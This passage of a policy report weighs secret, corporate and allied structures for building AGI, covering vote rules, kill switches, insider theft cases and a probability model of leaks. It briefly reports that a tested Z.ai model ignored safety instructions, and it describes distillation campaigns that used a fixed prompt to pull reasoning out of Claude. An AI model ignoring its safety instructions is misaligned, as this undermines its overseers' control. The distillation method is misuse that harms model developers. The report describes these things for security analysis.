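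His reasons are mostly political. Property rights are old and well tested, while a new international body would take years to negotiate. Foreign investors would share the profits, which might make their governments less hostile and a little less eager to race. An American national project would shut out the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere.

Bostrom would even let a rival state buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. He suggests several classes of share, with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and says a company could reserve the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If a company had 900 shares with one vote, 90 with ten votes and ten with 1,000 votes, a foreign state that held 200 of the one-vote shares would receive a fifth of the profits but cast only about 1.7 per cent of the votes.

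Shareholders don't normally see the weights or the training code, so shareholding adds much less risk of theft than a research partnership. Two parts of Bostrom's plan are harder to reconcile with classified work. Under the rules on foreign ownership of cleared firms, a company with large Chinese shareholders could probably do secret work only after removing most of the influence he wants them to have. He would also place some data centres abroad, as far as security allows, so that no single government could seize the whole company. Each foreign site that held the weights would be another place they could be stolen from.

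Under Bostrom's plan, the host government would have to promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. In June 2026, however, Trump said that his team would look into having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, predicted that foreigners would trust a company partly owned by the American government about as much as Americans trust Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm. The plan depends on foreign investors believing that the American government will keep its promises for decades, and these proposals give them reason to doubt it.

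### Outsiders who can spot danger

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argues against secrecy on safety grounds. If a developer builds AGI in secret, he says, perhaps a few dozen people will have to work out whether the latest system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of leaders will make decisions based on their reports. Thousands of capable researchers elsewhere could find mistakes, but they won't know what to look for. People inside the project may also be reluctant to challenge a plan that their careers depend on.

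His argument applies to companies as well as governments, since a company can also keep its best model to itself. But independent companies leave more ways for a warning to get out. In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints a later Axios article, adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of the report and said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. In a classified project, employees could have gone to prison for describing the models to a journalist, and the public would probably have heard nothing.

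These warnings came from employees, and outside experts still had little access. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that independent researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong and the important decisions have been made. It proposes examiners who would work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Amodei has asked Congress to consider similar evaluators, along with independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

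Permanent examiners would see unreleased models and internal research, so foreign intelligence services would want to recruit them, and developers would have to vet them as carefully as their own staff. The government could also put cleared examiners inside a classified project, which would partly address Kokotajlo's objection. But the government could not easily reproduce the pressure from competitors, journalists and former employees, who don't need the project's permission to criticise it.

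## The case for a project shared with allies

Allied governments could also criticise the project from outside, and unlike journalists or former employees, they could have votes in it. The most detailed plan for giving them votes is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes a US-led project overseen by a group of democracies. Forethought tentatively prefers this to a US-only project, regulated private companies or a project under the United Nations. It calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but the plan is specific enough to work out what each ally would gain and what it would need to know.

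### What allies would add

Allies would help pay for the project. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allied founders in its plan would together hold 15 per cent of the project, so they would pay roughly $150 billion towards a run of that size, and the United States would still pay more than half. Sharing the cost doesn't protect secrets, though some of the money could go on better security.

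Allies would also bring researchers. Forethought thinks that people from allied countries may become nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant, and that their governments could threaten to ban them from working on American projects. A joint project would be more likely to keep them, but each of them is another insider, so this benefit also adds security risk. Forethought makes a better security argument about American researchers. It expects the best of them to be reluctant to work for a government project, and thinks they would accept strict security rules more willingly if several governments were in charge, especially under a president they disliked. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how people would behave.

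A secure chip supply is a clearer security benefit. Allied governments could promise the project priority access to advanced chips, stop sales to hostile states and require chip companies to improve their cybersecurity. These measures would protect the project from being cut off and make its equipment harder to tamper with. But the United States could secure all of them through ordinary contracts and trade agreements, without sharing any training code with allies.

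Supplier countries may be less willing to settle for contracts if they think AGI is near, because they might fear losing all influence over their own future. Forethought says they could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China, build a rival project or even attack American data centres, though it admits that many of these threats look far-fetched today. If these threats became realistic, admitting the allies to the project would remove several potential enemies, a security benefit that no supply contract could fully replace.

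Pooled resources might also give the project a larger lead over its rivals, and so more room to pause. However, a rival that copied the weights would wipe out most of that lead. Forethought also wants members to stop frontier training outside the project, and it expects that a single developer would find it easier to secure its weights. That would improve security, but a purely American monopoly would offer the same benefit.

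The benefit Forethought cares about most is a check on any one state's power. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might go on to superintelligence and become a world government in practice. If several governments controlled the project and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Shared control would protect people from the project, but it wouldn't keep spies out. It may even make spying easier, because allies have to know about decisions to check them.

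### Nine founders, without Taiwan

Forethought proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence with one another. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are hard to replace in the chip industry.

The Five Eyes countries qualify because they have arrangements for handling each other's secrets, and the chip countries qualify because they have bargaining power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) noted that a project limited to the Five Eyes would have fewer problems with trust and information sharing. Adding four more founders, as the 2026 plan does, gives up some of that trust in exchange for a more secure chip supply.

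Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list, despite its importance to the chip supply, to improve the chances that China will join. According to a footnote in the newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get its shares at a discount in return for chip factories. The project would therefore depend on Taiwan while giving it much less say than New Zealand, and Taiwan would have to accept this partly to please China, the state most likely to attack it.

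Other countries, China included, could join later as ordinary members by buying shares and accepting the rules. Companies could buy non-voting shares. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a common measure of the computing power used in training. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research.

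Countries that stayed outside the project but gave up frontier training would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity, and a promise that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI products.

### Who could pass a major decision

The United States holds 52% of the equity, the other eight founders share 15%, and countries in good standing hold 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to non-founding members and companies. Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States can win any ordinary vote by itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the aim is to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving allies influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project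 from day to day.

Major decisions need the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the model, what values it should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. The table below assumes that all 100 points carry votes and that the eight allies split their 15 equally, which gives each just under 1.9. A decision therefore needs at least 66.7 votes.

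| Who agrees | Votes | Founders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | 1 | Fails both tests |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4 | 6 | Fails on votes |
| United States, five other founders and outside holders with 6 votes | 67.4 | 6 | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67 | 9 | Passes, just |
| United States and every holder outside the founding group | 85 | 1 | Fails on founders |
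| Everyone except the United States | 48 | 8 | Fails on votes |

The United States can block any major decision, because all the other holders together have only 48 votes. It can't pass one alone, because it would need almost 15 more votes and the agreement of five more founders. Each founder's agreement counts equally whatever its share, New Zealand's as much as America's, so any four US allies could also block a decision by leaving only five founders in favour.

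The draft treaty that Forethought attaches to its plan gives the allies weaker protection. It requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the founders' test, so the United States and new investors holding 15 votes could together overrule all eight founding allies.

Forethought also doesn't say whether shares without votes still count towards the total. If they didn't, and companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes. That is two thirds, enough to pass a major decision under the draft treaty without any ally's support.

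The draft treaty does not list security rules among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably set them itself, without an ally being able to veto them. But the treaty invites all countries to join, and turning away a willing applicant is a major decision. If China offered to invest and to follow the rules, the United States could not keep it out without the votes of others. Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would also have a seat on the board of governors, so the United States might have to brief the government it most suspects of spying.

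### Checks that don't depend on votes

Punishing a member for breaking the rules is also a major decision, so the United States could veto its own punishment. Forethought worries in particular that the United States might seize full control of the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. It therefore proposes physical safeguards that would work even if the United States ignored the treaty.

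Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of all nine founders would have kill switches for the data centres, though an enemy who got hold of one could use it too. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse this. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own.

The project would also encrypt the model's weights, if this proved technically feasible, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Forethought suggests giving each founder part of a threshold key, a decryption key that works only when a set number of holders act together.

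These safeguards would take a lot of work. The draft treaty defines a secure model as one that even a state's hackers cannot steal and that cannot realistically be altered into an unsafe one. That is close to RAND's SL5, with protection against tampering added. Every foreign data centre that ran the model would have to meet the same standard. Harris and Harris were told that even SL4 would be slow to reach. The project would need to meet a higher standard than that in several countries, under different laws and with different guards. An American project could put all that effort into fewer sites.

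The Five Eyes countries could probably manage this sooner than the others because they have long protected one another's secrets. Forethought does not say which allies should host the data centres. The draft treaty would let a government that wanted allied votes but fewer foreign sites put the whole foreign half in one or two of the best-protected countries. The other founders would then have less physical control over the project, because their switches would depend on machinery in another country.

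### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had a large technical lead in the early 1960s and could have built the network alone. It preferred a joint system because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and because satellites were useless without ground stations in other countries.

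In 1964, only two years after Congress passed the law that started the process, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed temporary agreements for a shared communications satellite system. The American government had set up a private company, COMSAT, which managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The United States started with just over 60 per cent of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic.

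The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required more than the American vote for fourteen kinds of decision at Intelsat. Members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States, held alone. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not pass one without allies, as in Forethought's plan for AGI. If members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the margin could drop to 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so with their support the United States could go ahead without the Europeans.

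Forethought's plan has no such deadline. A deadlock over releasing a model would leave it unreleased, which is the cautious outcome, but a deadlock over enforcement would let a member that broke the rules go unpunished.

Intelsat is a much weaker guide to keeping secrets because it had few. Any state in the International Telecommunication Union could apply, and by the end of 1965 Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen had joined. Contractors had to disclose the inventions and technical data that came directly from their work, and members could use them in the common system without paying royalties.

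The duty to disclose had an important exception for rockets and launches, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. *NSAM 338* (1965), a US presidential directive, also supported a single global satellite system but allowed the government to withhold space technology from other countries. Armed forces ran separate, classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them.

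Intelsat worked partly because its members could share the satellites without sharing the rockets. It is hard to see how an AGI project could separate its uses in this way. The same model might design medicines, plan military operations and break into computers, so a partner with full access for one purpose could use it for the others. Forethought accepts that military uses make sharing harder. It suggests giving full technical access only to a few founders, and hopes that AI might one day monitor how people use the underlying model.

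Allies also have more bargaining power now, because the United States did not need European technology for its satellites but needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. They therefore have a stronger reason to demand real influence, which would probably make negotiations slower.

American control of Intelsat didn't last. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, and COMSAT stopped managing Intelsat in 1979. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the allies gained power over the project in that negotiation, they could ask for more access to it, and the United States could not take back anything they had already learned.

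### More members and perhaps fewer thieves

Forethought concedes that an international project has more actors than an American one and that this could make information security harder, but it does not estimate how much harder. That depends largely on what the allies would need to know in order to vote. A government can't sensibly decide whether to deploy a model without seeing test results, and it can't judge those results without specialists who understand them. If each of the eight allies cleared only ten people, 80 more people would know what the model could do. None of them would need the weights or the training code, so the project's plans and capabilities would be more exposed than its methods.

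Whether a joint project would improve security also depends on what it would replace. Forethought expects it to be better protected than private companies because governments would be more involved. A joint project could therefore be less secure than a purely American one but still more secure than today's companies.

Forethought argues that countries outside the project should have less reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or threaten war if they benefit from it, and weighs this against the drawbacks of extra members. This is why the plan gives so much to countries in good standing. The companion note on world government makes the argument more urgent, because a state that expected the first AGI project to rule the world might do almost anything to stop it.

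The equity on offer is small. Half of the ten percentage points is split equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries took part, one with a sixth of the world's people, roughly China's share, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project. That stake could still be worth a great deal if AGI were as valuable as Forethought expects, and the country would also have access to the models.

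But a state could accept all of this and keep spying. Countries that carry out cyberattacks on members lose their good standing, but only if the members catch them. Inspectors have some chance of finding the big data centres that large training runs need, whereas a spy who copies a file may leave no trace. The threat of losing benefits should therefore deter open racing much better than it deters theft.

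A project shared with allies might reduce rivals' fear more than one run by the United States alone. A state may want the weights mainly because it fears what the project's owners will do with them, and a believable promise to respect its sovereignty would remove part of that motive. But the promise would matter most after the project had become too powerful for anyone to enforce it. Allied founders with real vetoes could make the promise somewhat more believable, because the United States would need their agreement on the most important uses of the model. This is probably the best security argument for sharing control, but it depends on rivals believing that the vetoes would hold.

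### A smaller circle for defence

A government could also work closely with allies without sharing the development of AGI. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) proposes a coalition to study what hostile states and criminals might do with advanced AI and prepare countermeasures. Zelikow and Cuéllar wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, who headed RAND. The paper takes no position on how soon AGI will arrive. It compares the defensive work to a base camp and leaves for later how governments should push for the summit.

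Zelikow and colleagues would begin with the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, and expand it with care. The two institutes had already signed an agreement to work together and had begun testing companies' models before release. They say that extending the coalition to all the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", because that alliance grew out of wartime cooperation on intercepted communications. They think the alliance offers useful experience in building trust and catching spies, but that each country should join the AI coalition on its own merits. Forethought would instead make all five countries founders because they already share sensitive information.

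Private companies would do most of the work, since Zelikow and his co-authors see no prospect of governments matching the companies' money, staff and knowledge. The coalition would need to be international to attract those staff, because leading researchers come from many countries and enough of them would have to believe that the work made several countries safer, not just one. Zelikow and his co-authors warn that ordinary national security habits, including American rules on arms exports, would obstruct this cooperation. They favour keeping civilian institutes in the lead, with links to the intelligence and defence agencies.

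Zelikow and colleagues describe a separate, wider group for chip suppliers, drawing on the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel, which dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. In one version, other countries could share the benefits of safe AI if they accepted safeguards on their own AI work, which chip export controls would help enforce. Even China could join if it set up its own safety institute. Suppliers could therefore help protect the hardware without learning the coalition's secrets, and China could join without Taiwan being excluded.

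This arrangement exposes fewer training methods than a joint AGI project would, but its secrets would still be dangerous if they leaked. To learn what an enemy could do, the coalition might have to train models specifically to be capable of terrible harm, and combine them with classified data. Zelikow and colleagues think this work will probably need SL5 protection, and that only a few governments may be able to guard the data centres used for it. A leak could give an attacker both a working weapon and notes on the defences against it.

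The coalition would also give allies much less power than Forethought's plan would. Its members would know a good deal about the dangers of advanced AI, but they would have no vote on whether the United States built AGI, which company it hired, or when it deployed the result.

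## Does each added company make theft more likely?

Supporters of a closed project and supporters of a shared one disagree about the value of new members, but nearly all of them assume that each member adds some risk of theft. A simple probability model supports that assumption for most partners. It also shows that one careless company can add more risk than five careful ones combined, so a government that considers only the number of partners will misjudge the risk.

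### The basic arithmetic

Suppose several companies each hold a full copy of the project's secrets. Each has some chance, p, of losing them in a given year, and one company's failure makes another's no more or less likely. The secrets stay safe for the year only if every company keeps them. To find the chance of that, multiply together each company's chance of keeping them. The chance of at least one loss is whatever remains:

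1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probabilities in this model are invented to show how the formula behaves. If five companies each have a 2% chance of losing the secrets in a year, the chance that all five keep them is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the chance that at least one loses them is about 9.6%.

If the government then admits a sixth company with poor security and a 20% chance of a loss, the project's risk rises to 27.7%. Improving the newcomer's security until its chance of a loss fell to 5% would lower the project's risk to 14.1%. Expelling two of the more secure companies instead would lower it only to 24.7%, even though the project would have four members rather than six.

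The risk also builds up over time. Over five years, the five good companies would have a 39.7% chance of losing the secrets at least once, and adding the weak newcomer would raise that to 80.2%. AI advances quickly, so a method stolen in the first year may be worth little by the fifth. But a government that expects to need secrecy for that long should be stricter about whom it admits.

### When a partner is worth admitting

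A newcomer does extra harm only if everyone else has kept the secrets, because a thief gains nothing by stealing the same thing twice. If the existing members have a chance P of a loss and the newcomer has a chance q, the newcomer adds (1 − P) × q to the project's risk. Call the cost of a loss L and the value of what the newcomer brings B. The government should admit it if

B > (1 − P) × q × L

If a theft would cost 100 units, the weak sixth company has to bring more than 18.1 units of benefit, because it adds 18.1 percentage points of risk. With better security, it adds 4.5 points and has to bring more than 4.5 units. If the government needs the company, it should therefore be willing to spend up to 13.6 units on improving the company's security.

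A new member adds less risk if the project is already likely to lose its secrets. If the existing members already had a 50% chance of a loss, the weak company would add ten percentage points instead of 18. If China already knows every algorithmic secret, as Harris and Harris say the government should assume, one more leaky partner would reveal little to China today, but much more after the government had fixed the existing leaks. A well-protected project therefore has more reason to be selective about its members than a badly protected one. A project whose secrets China already has could still lose them to Russia or a criminal gang, so the estimated harm from a loss has to cover each likely thief.

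The benefit of adding a company can include better security. Suppose the sixth company has a 2% chance of a loss, like the other five, but its security team helps them cut theirs to 1%. The project's risk then falls from 9.6% to 6.8%. This is the clearest case in which adding a partner doesn't make theft more likely. A large cloud company with experienced defenders might improve security this much, but a small supplier probably wouldn't.

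L is the hardest number to estimate. The theft of a model that helps engineers write software might cost a few billion dollars. The theft of AGI by a hostile state might do so much damage that no partner's contribution could outweigh even a 1% chance of it. In that case, the rule nearly amounts to sharing the weights only with partners the government can't do without. The government could still hire many other companies, as long as they never held anything whose theft would do that much damage.

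### What the formula leaves out

Most partners would see only part of the project. If the weak sixth company held a fifth of the secrets by value, the expected loss from including it would fall from 18.1 units to 3.6, slightly less than from giving all the secrets to a company with a 5% chance of losing them. Limiting what a partner holds can therefore work as well as improving its security, and the government could do both. It could also split the key that unlocks the weights among several holders.

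Partners also share suppliers, so their failures aren't really independent. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish describes Lapsus$, a hacking group whose members behaved much like teenagers and used no advanced tools. The group tricked its way into Nvidia and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. It also broke into Okta, a supplier that checks log-ins for other companies.

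If five partners relied on one such supplier, a single break-in might expose all five. For a secret that all five hold, this would be no worse than a break-in at one partner. But it would be much worse if the project had divided its secrets into compartments, which work only if a thief who gets into one can't get into the rest. If the supplier itself had a 3% chance of failure, that would also raise the five companies' total risk from 9.6% to 12.3%, but a sixth company that used the same supplier wouldn't add that 3% again.

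The formula also assumes that attackers spread their efforts without regard to which member is weakest, but a skilled intelligence service would look for the easiest way in. The table compares the basic model with one in which a single attacker makes one serious attempt a year, always on the weakest member.

| Members | Risk if losses are independent | Risk if one attacker picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|
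| Five companies at 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| The same five, plus one at 20% | 27.7% | 20% |
| The same five, plus one at 5% | 14.1% | 5% |
| Three companies at 2%, plus one at 20% | 24.7% | 20% |

The two models give different risks of theft for the five companies with good security, but in both, the weak newcomer adds about 18 points. If an attacker looks for the weakest member, expelling two of the good companies does not reduce the risk. The government should spend its money on securing the weakest member first, then whichever company has become the weakest.

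An attacker might also try harder when there is more to steal, as Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought warned might happen with a single project. If a merger doubled the risk at each of the five good companies to 4%, the total risk would rise to 18.5% even with no new members. Admitting a sixth company with a 10% chance of a loss would raise the total by about the same amount.

Hadshar and Davidson also point out that the number of security systems that could fail grows with the number of projects, while the numbers of people and buildings grow with the total size of the effort. Suppose that one cleared person in 10,000 steals something each year. A company of 1,000 such people would have a 9.5% chance of at least one theft in a year, and three such companies would have a 25.9% chance. If the government merged the three, the chance would still be 25.9%, because the merged project would still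 employ 3,000 people. If a single project hired many more people than the separate companies would have, it could be easier to steal from, even with fewer computer networks to guard. By the same reasoning, a specialist firm with 50 cleared staff would add only about half a percentage point. The government would therefore learn more about this kind of risk from a list of everyone with access than from a list of partners.

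### Two insiders, one proven

Past thefts give some idea of how large p might be. The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets includes no model weights.

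Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google identity card while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

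In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which involves intent to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge overturned part of the verdict on 20 August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the order, in which the judge found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the uploads that they would help the Chinese government.

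The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities.

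Ding's theft counts the same in the probability model whether he meant to help Beijing or only himself, because the secrets left Google either way. His motive affects how much harm the theft causes, though, because a small start-up with few chips can do much less with Google's designs than a state can. The case also shows that a thief doesn't need to be a trained spy. Google has far more security staff than most possible partners, yet Ding's uploads went on for about 11 months.

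The second case is still an allegation. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of secretly recording conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. According to the criminal complaint, on 30 September staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, half a dozen times. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television.

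OpenAI fired the engineer accused of trying to record confidential meetings, and said it had no sign that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to prosecutors, people used the meeting room to discuss research and product plans, as well as dealings with government agencies and business partners. In a joint project, a recorder in one member's meeting room could therefore capture other members' secrets, even if the weights were strictly protected.

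Officials have not called the case state-sponsored. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that commercial and state espionage were both "realities" and cited the case as an example of how far people would go to overtake the United States, but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not blame a government for it. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state. A week later they said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, the judge released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers want a delay. An engineering lead could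 have had company secrets on his computer for ordinary reasons, so the trial will have to settle what the material shows.

These cases allow a crude estimate. Five leading developers over the five years from 2022 to 2026 make 25 company-years. One theft in that period would be a rate of 4% per company per year, and two would be 8%. With five partners, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18.5% at the lower rate and 34.1% at the higher one.

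The estimate could be far too low. Ladish notes that most of the targets in leaked American intelligence records never appeared in public reports of hacking, so state attacks on AI companies may also go unreported. The estimate could also be too high for the secrets that matter most, because Ding took no model weights and OpenAI says it has no sign that its engineer took any. The public cases are better evidence that insiders steal secrets than they are of how often states succeed.

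### Attackers who move to softer targets

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, that is, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Its threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals secretly distilling its models because they can acquire strong abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

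The largest campaign came from operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They then used those records to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot AI and 12.1 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek.

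These figures are Anthropic's own. In July, before the report came out, Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design. But on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cyber security agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American frontier models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models among the targets, as well as Claude.

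The most useful detail for a classified project is that the laboratories switched targets when one became harder. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, first targeted the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too strong and turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. As Anthropic and OpenAI blocked more of these campaigns, Moonshot began to distil from models by Google and Meta, according to a person familiar with its work whom Reuters quotes in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

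This supports the second column of the table more than the first. A partner that improves its security protects itself but makes the next-weakest partner a more attractive target. If several members of a project offered access to the same model, the strictest member's limits would achieve little, because a distiller could query the model through the member with the loosest limits.

The defences still helped. The same report says that better safeguards were one reason Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship model, and that they had slowed Moonshot too. Attackers who have to move on lose time, and a project may only need to keep its lead for a year or two.

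Cleared partners would find it harder to copy a model by distillation than anonymous customers do. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 470 exchanges a day for each account over three months. Ten analysts who each asked 100 questions a day would need more than 400 years to match that campaign's total, and roughly two years to match one of Zhipu's smaller efforts, which made about 770,000 exchanges in ten days. An analyst with a script could ask far more, so the project would need a daily limit for each user and someone to check unusual cases. With those in place, distillation by a small partner would probably be slow enough to catch.

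Distillation also exposed data from some of the copiers' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed some requests meant for its Kimi model to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did much the same. Some of the exchanges Anthropic saw in these campaigns contained sensitive information about multinational companies and people linked to governments. A partner's employee who pasted project notes into an unapproved chatbot could therefore send them to a second company without knowing it.

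### One tester for several developers

Outside testers are the clearest example of a shared supplier. Meta and Google both linked breaches during tests in 2026 to the same firm, Irregular, which researches the security of AI systems. These breaches shouldn't be counted as thefts, but they matter because a mistake at one tester could affect both companies, while the formula would treat them as separate risks.

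Irregular also examines models from outside the United States. Mint reports that Irregular found that a Z.ai model carried out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations and ignored safety instructions in separate tests. A tester learns from such work which models are good at hacking and which safeguards fail. If the same firm tested every member's models, it would hold a comparison of the project's weaknesses that no single developer had.

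A project with several partners can't easily avoid this, because few firms know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. It could split the work between two testers, but each would see less of the whole and might miss a danger that appears only when the parts are combined. It could also make the tester work in the developer's building, on the developer's machines, so that results never leave. That would be slower, and the tester's staff would still leave with what they remembered.

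### How secure the companies are now

Public judgements of the companies' security are few and informal. The most direct is still Ladish's guess in February 2024 that they were at SL2 to SL3. He had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, and he warned that companies might differ quite a bit. Harris and Harris's expert expected SL4 to take 18 months or more, which implies that the laboratories were still at SL3 or below in April 2025.

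Both judgements are now old, and the companies have hired many more security staff since. But neither new staff nor a company's own assurances prove that it has reached a given security level, so a government choosing partners should assume each company is at about SL3 until the government's own inspectors find otherwise.

The OpenAI case fits that assumption. SL3 defences are meant to cover insiders, and OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone planted it. It used its own AI models to examine the device and identify a suspect. However, a sensitive meeting room had no camera, and an employee without permission to enter allegedly got in. A company that had fully reached SL3 would probably have controlled access to the room. This evidence comes from only one room, though, and OpenAI may guard its weights much more carefully than its meetings.

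The admission rule has to subtract the cost of raising a partner's security level from the benefit of admitting that partner. Ladish, citing RAND's early work, said that SL5 might need up to five years of research. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's total budget. On that guess, each partner that spends $3 billion a year would need about $1 billion a year for security. He expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 and perhaps some to SL4.

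If he was right, a government that wants SL5 would have to pay most of the difference. It could afford to do so for one or two partners that hold the weights, but the rest would have to accept less protection and less access.

### Foreign staff: exclude them or vet them?

Both insider cases involved foreign nationals, and some campaigners have concluded from this that foreign employees are a security risk. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that wants more democratic control over AI and has raised particular concern about foreign employees at AI companies. She calls the lack of federal safeguards at these companies a national security threat. Mint quotes her argument that "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information", since a rival can learn a lot from what a company is working on and who its partners are. Her reported remarks don't call for a ban on foreign staff,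 but a ban would be the simplest way to act on them.

The alternative is the risk-based vetting that Khawam and Schnabel proposed in July 2026, before the arrest at OpenAI and before the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions.

The two cases are weaker evidence for exclusion than they look, because a large share of the companies' researchers come from abroad. If 60% of staff were foreign nationals, and nationality had nothing to do with theft, two thieves picked at random would both be foreign 36% of the time. One of the cases is also still an unproven charge. But foreign intelligence services pressure people through relatives at home, as Harris and Harris's interviewees described, so nationality probably has some connection with risk.

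Suppose a project has 10,000 staff, half of them foreign. Ten of the staff would steal its secrets, and eight of those ten are foreign. Excluding every foreigner would remove eight thieves and 4,992 honest people, leaving two thieves. Vetting everyone instead, with checks that caught 60% of thieves and wrongly rejected 5% of honest staff, would remove six thieves and about 500 honest people, leaving four thieves.

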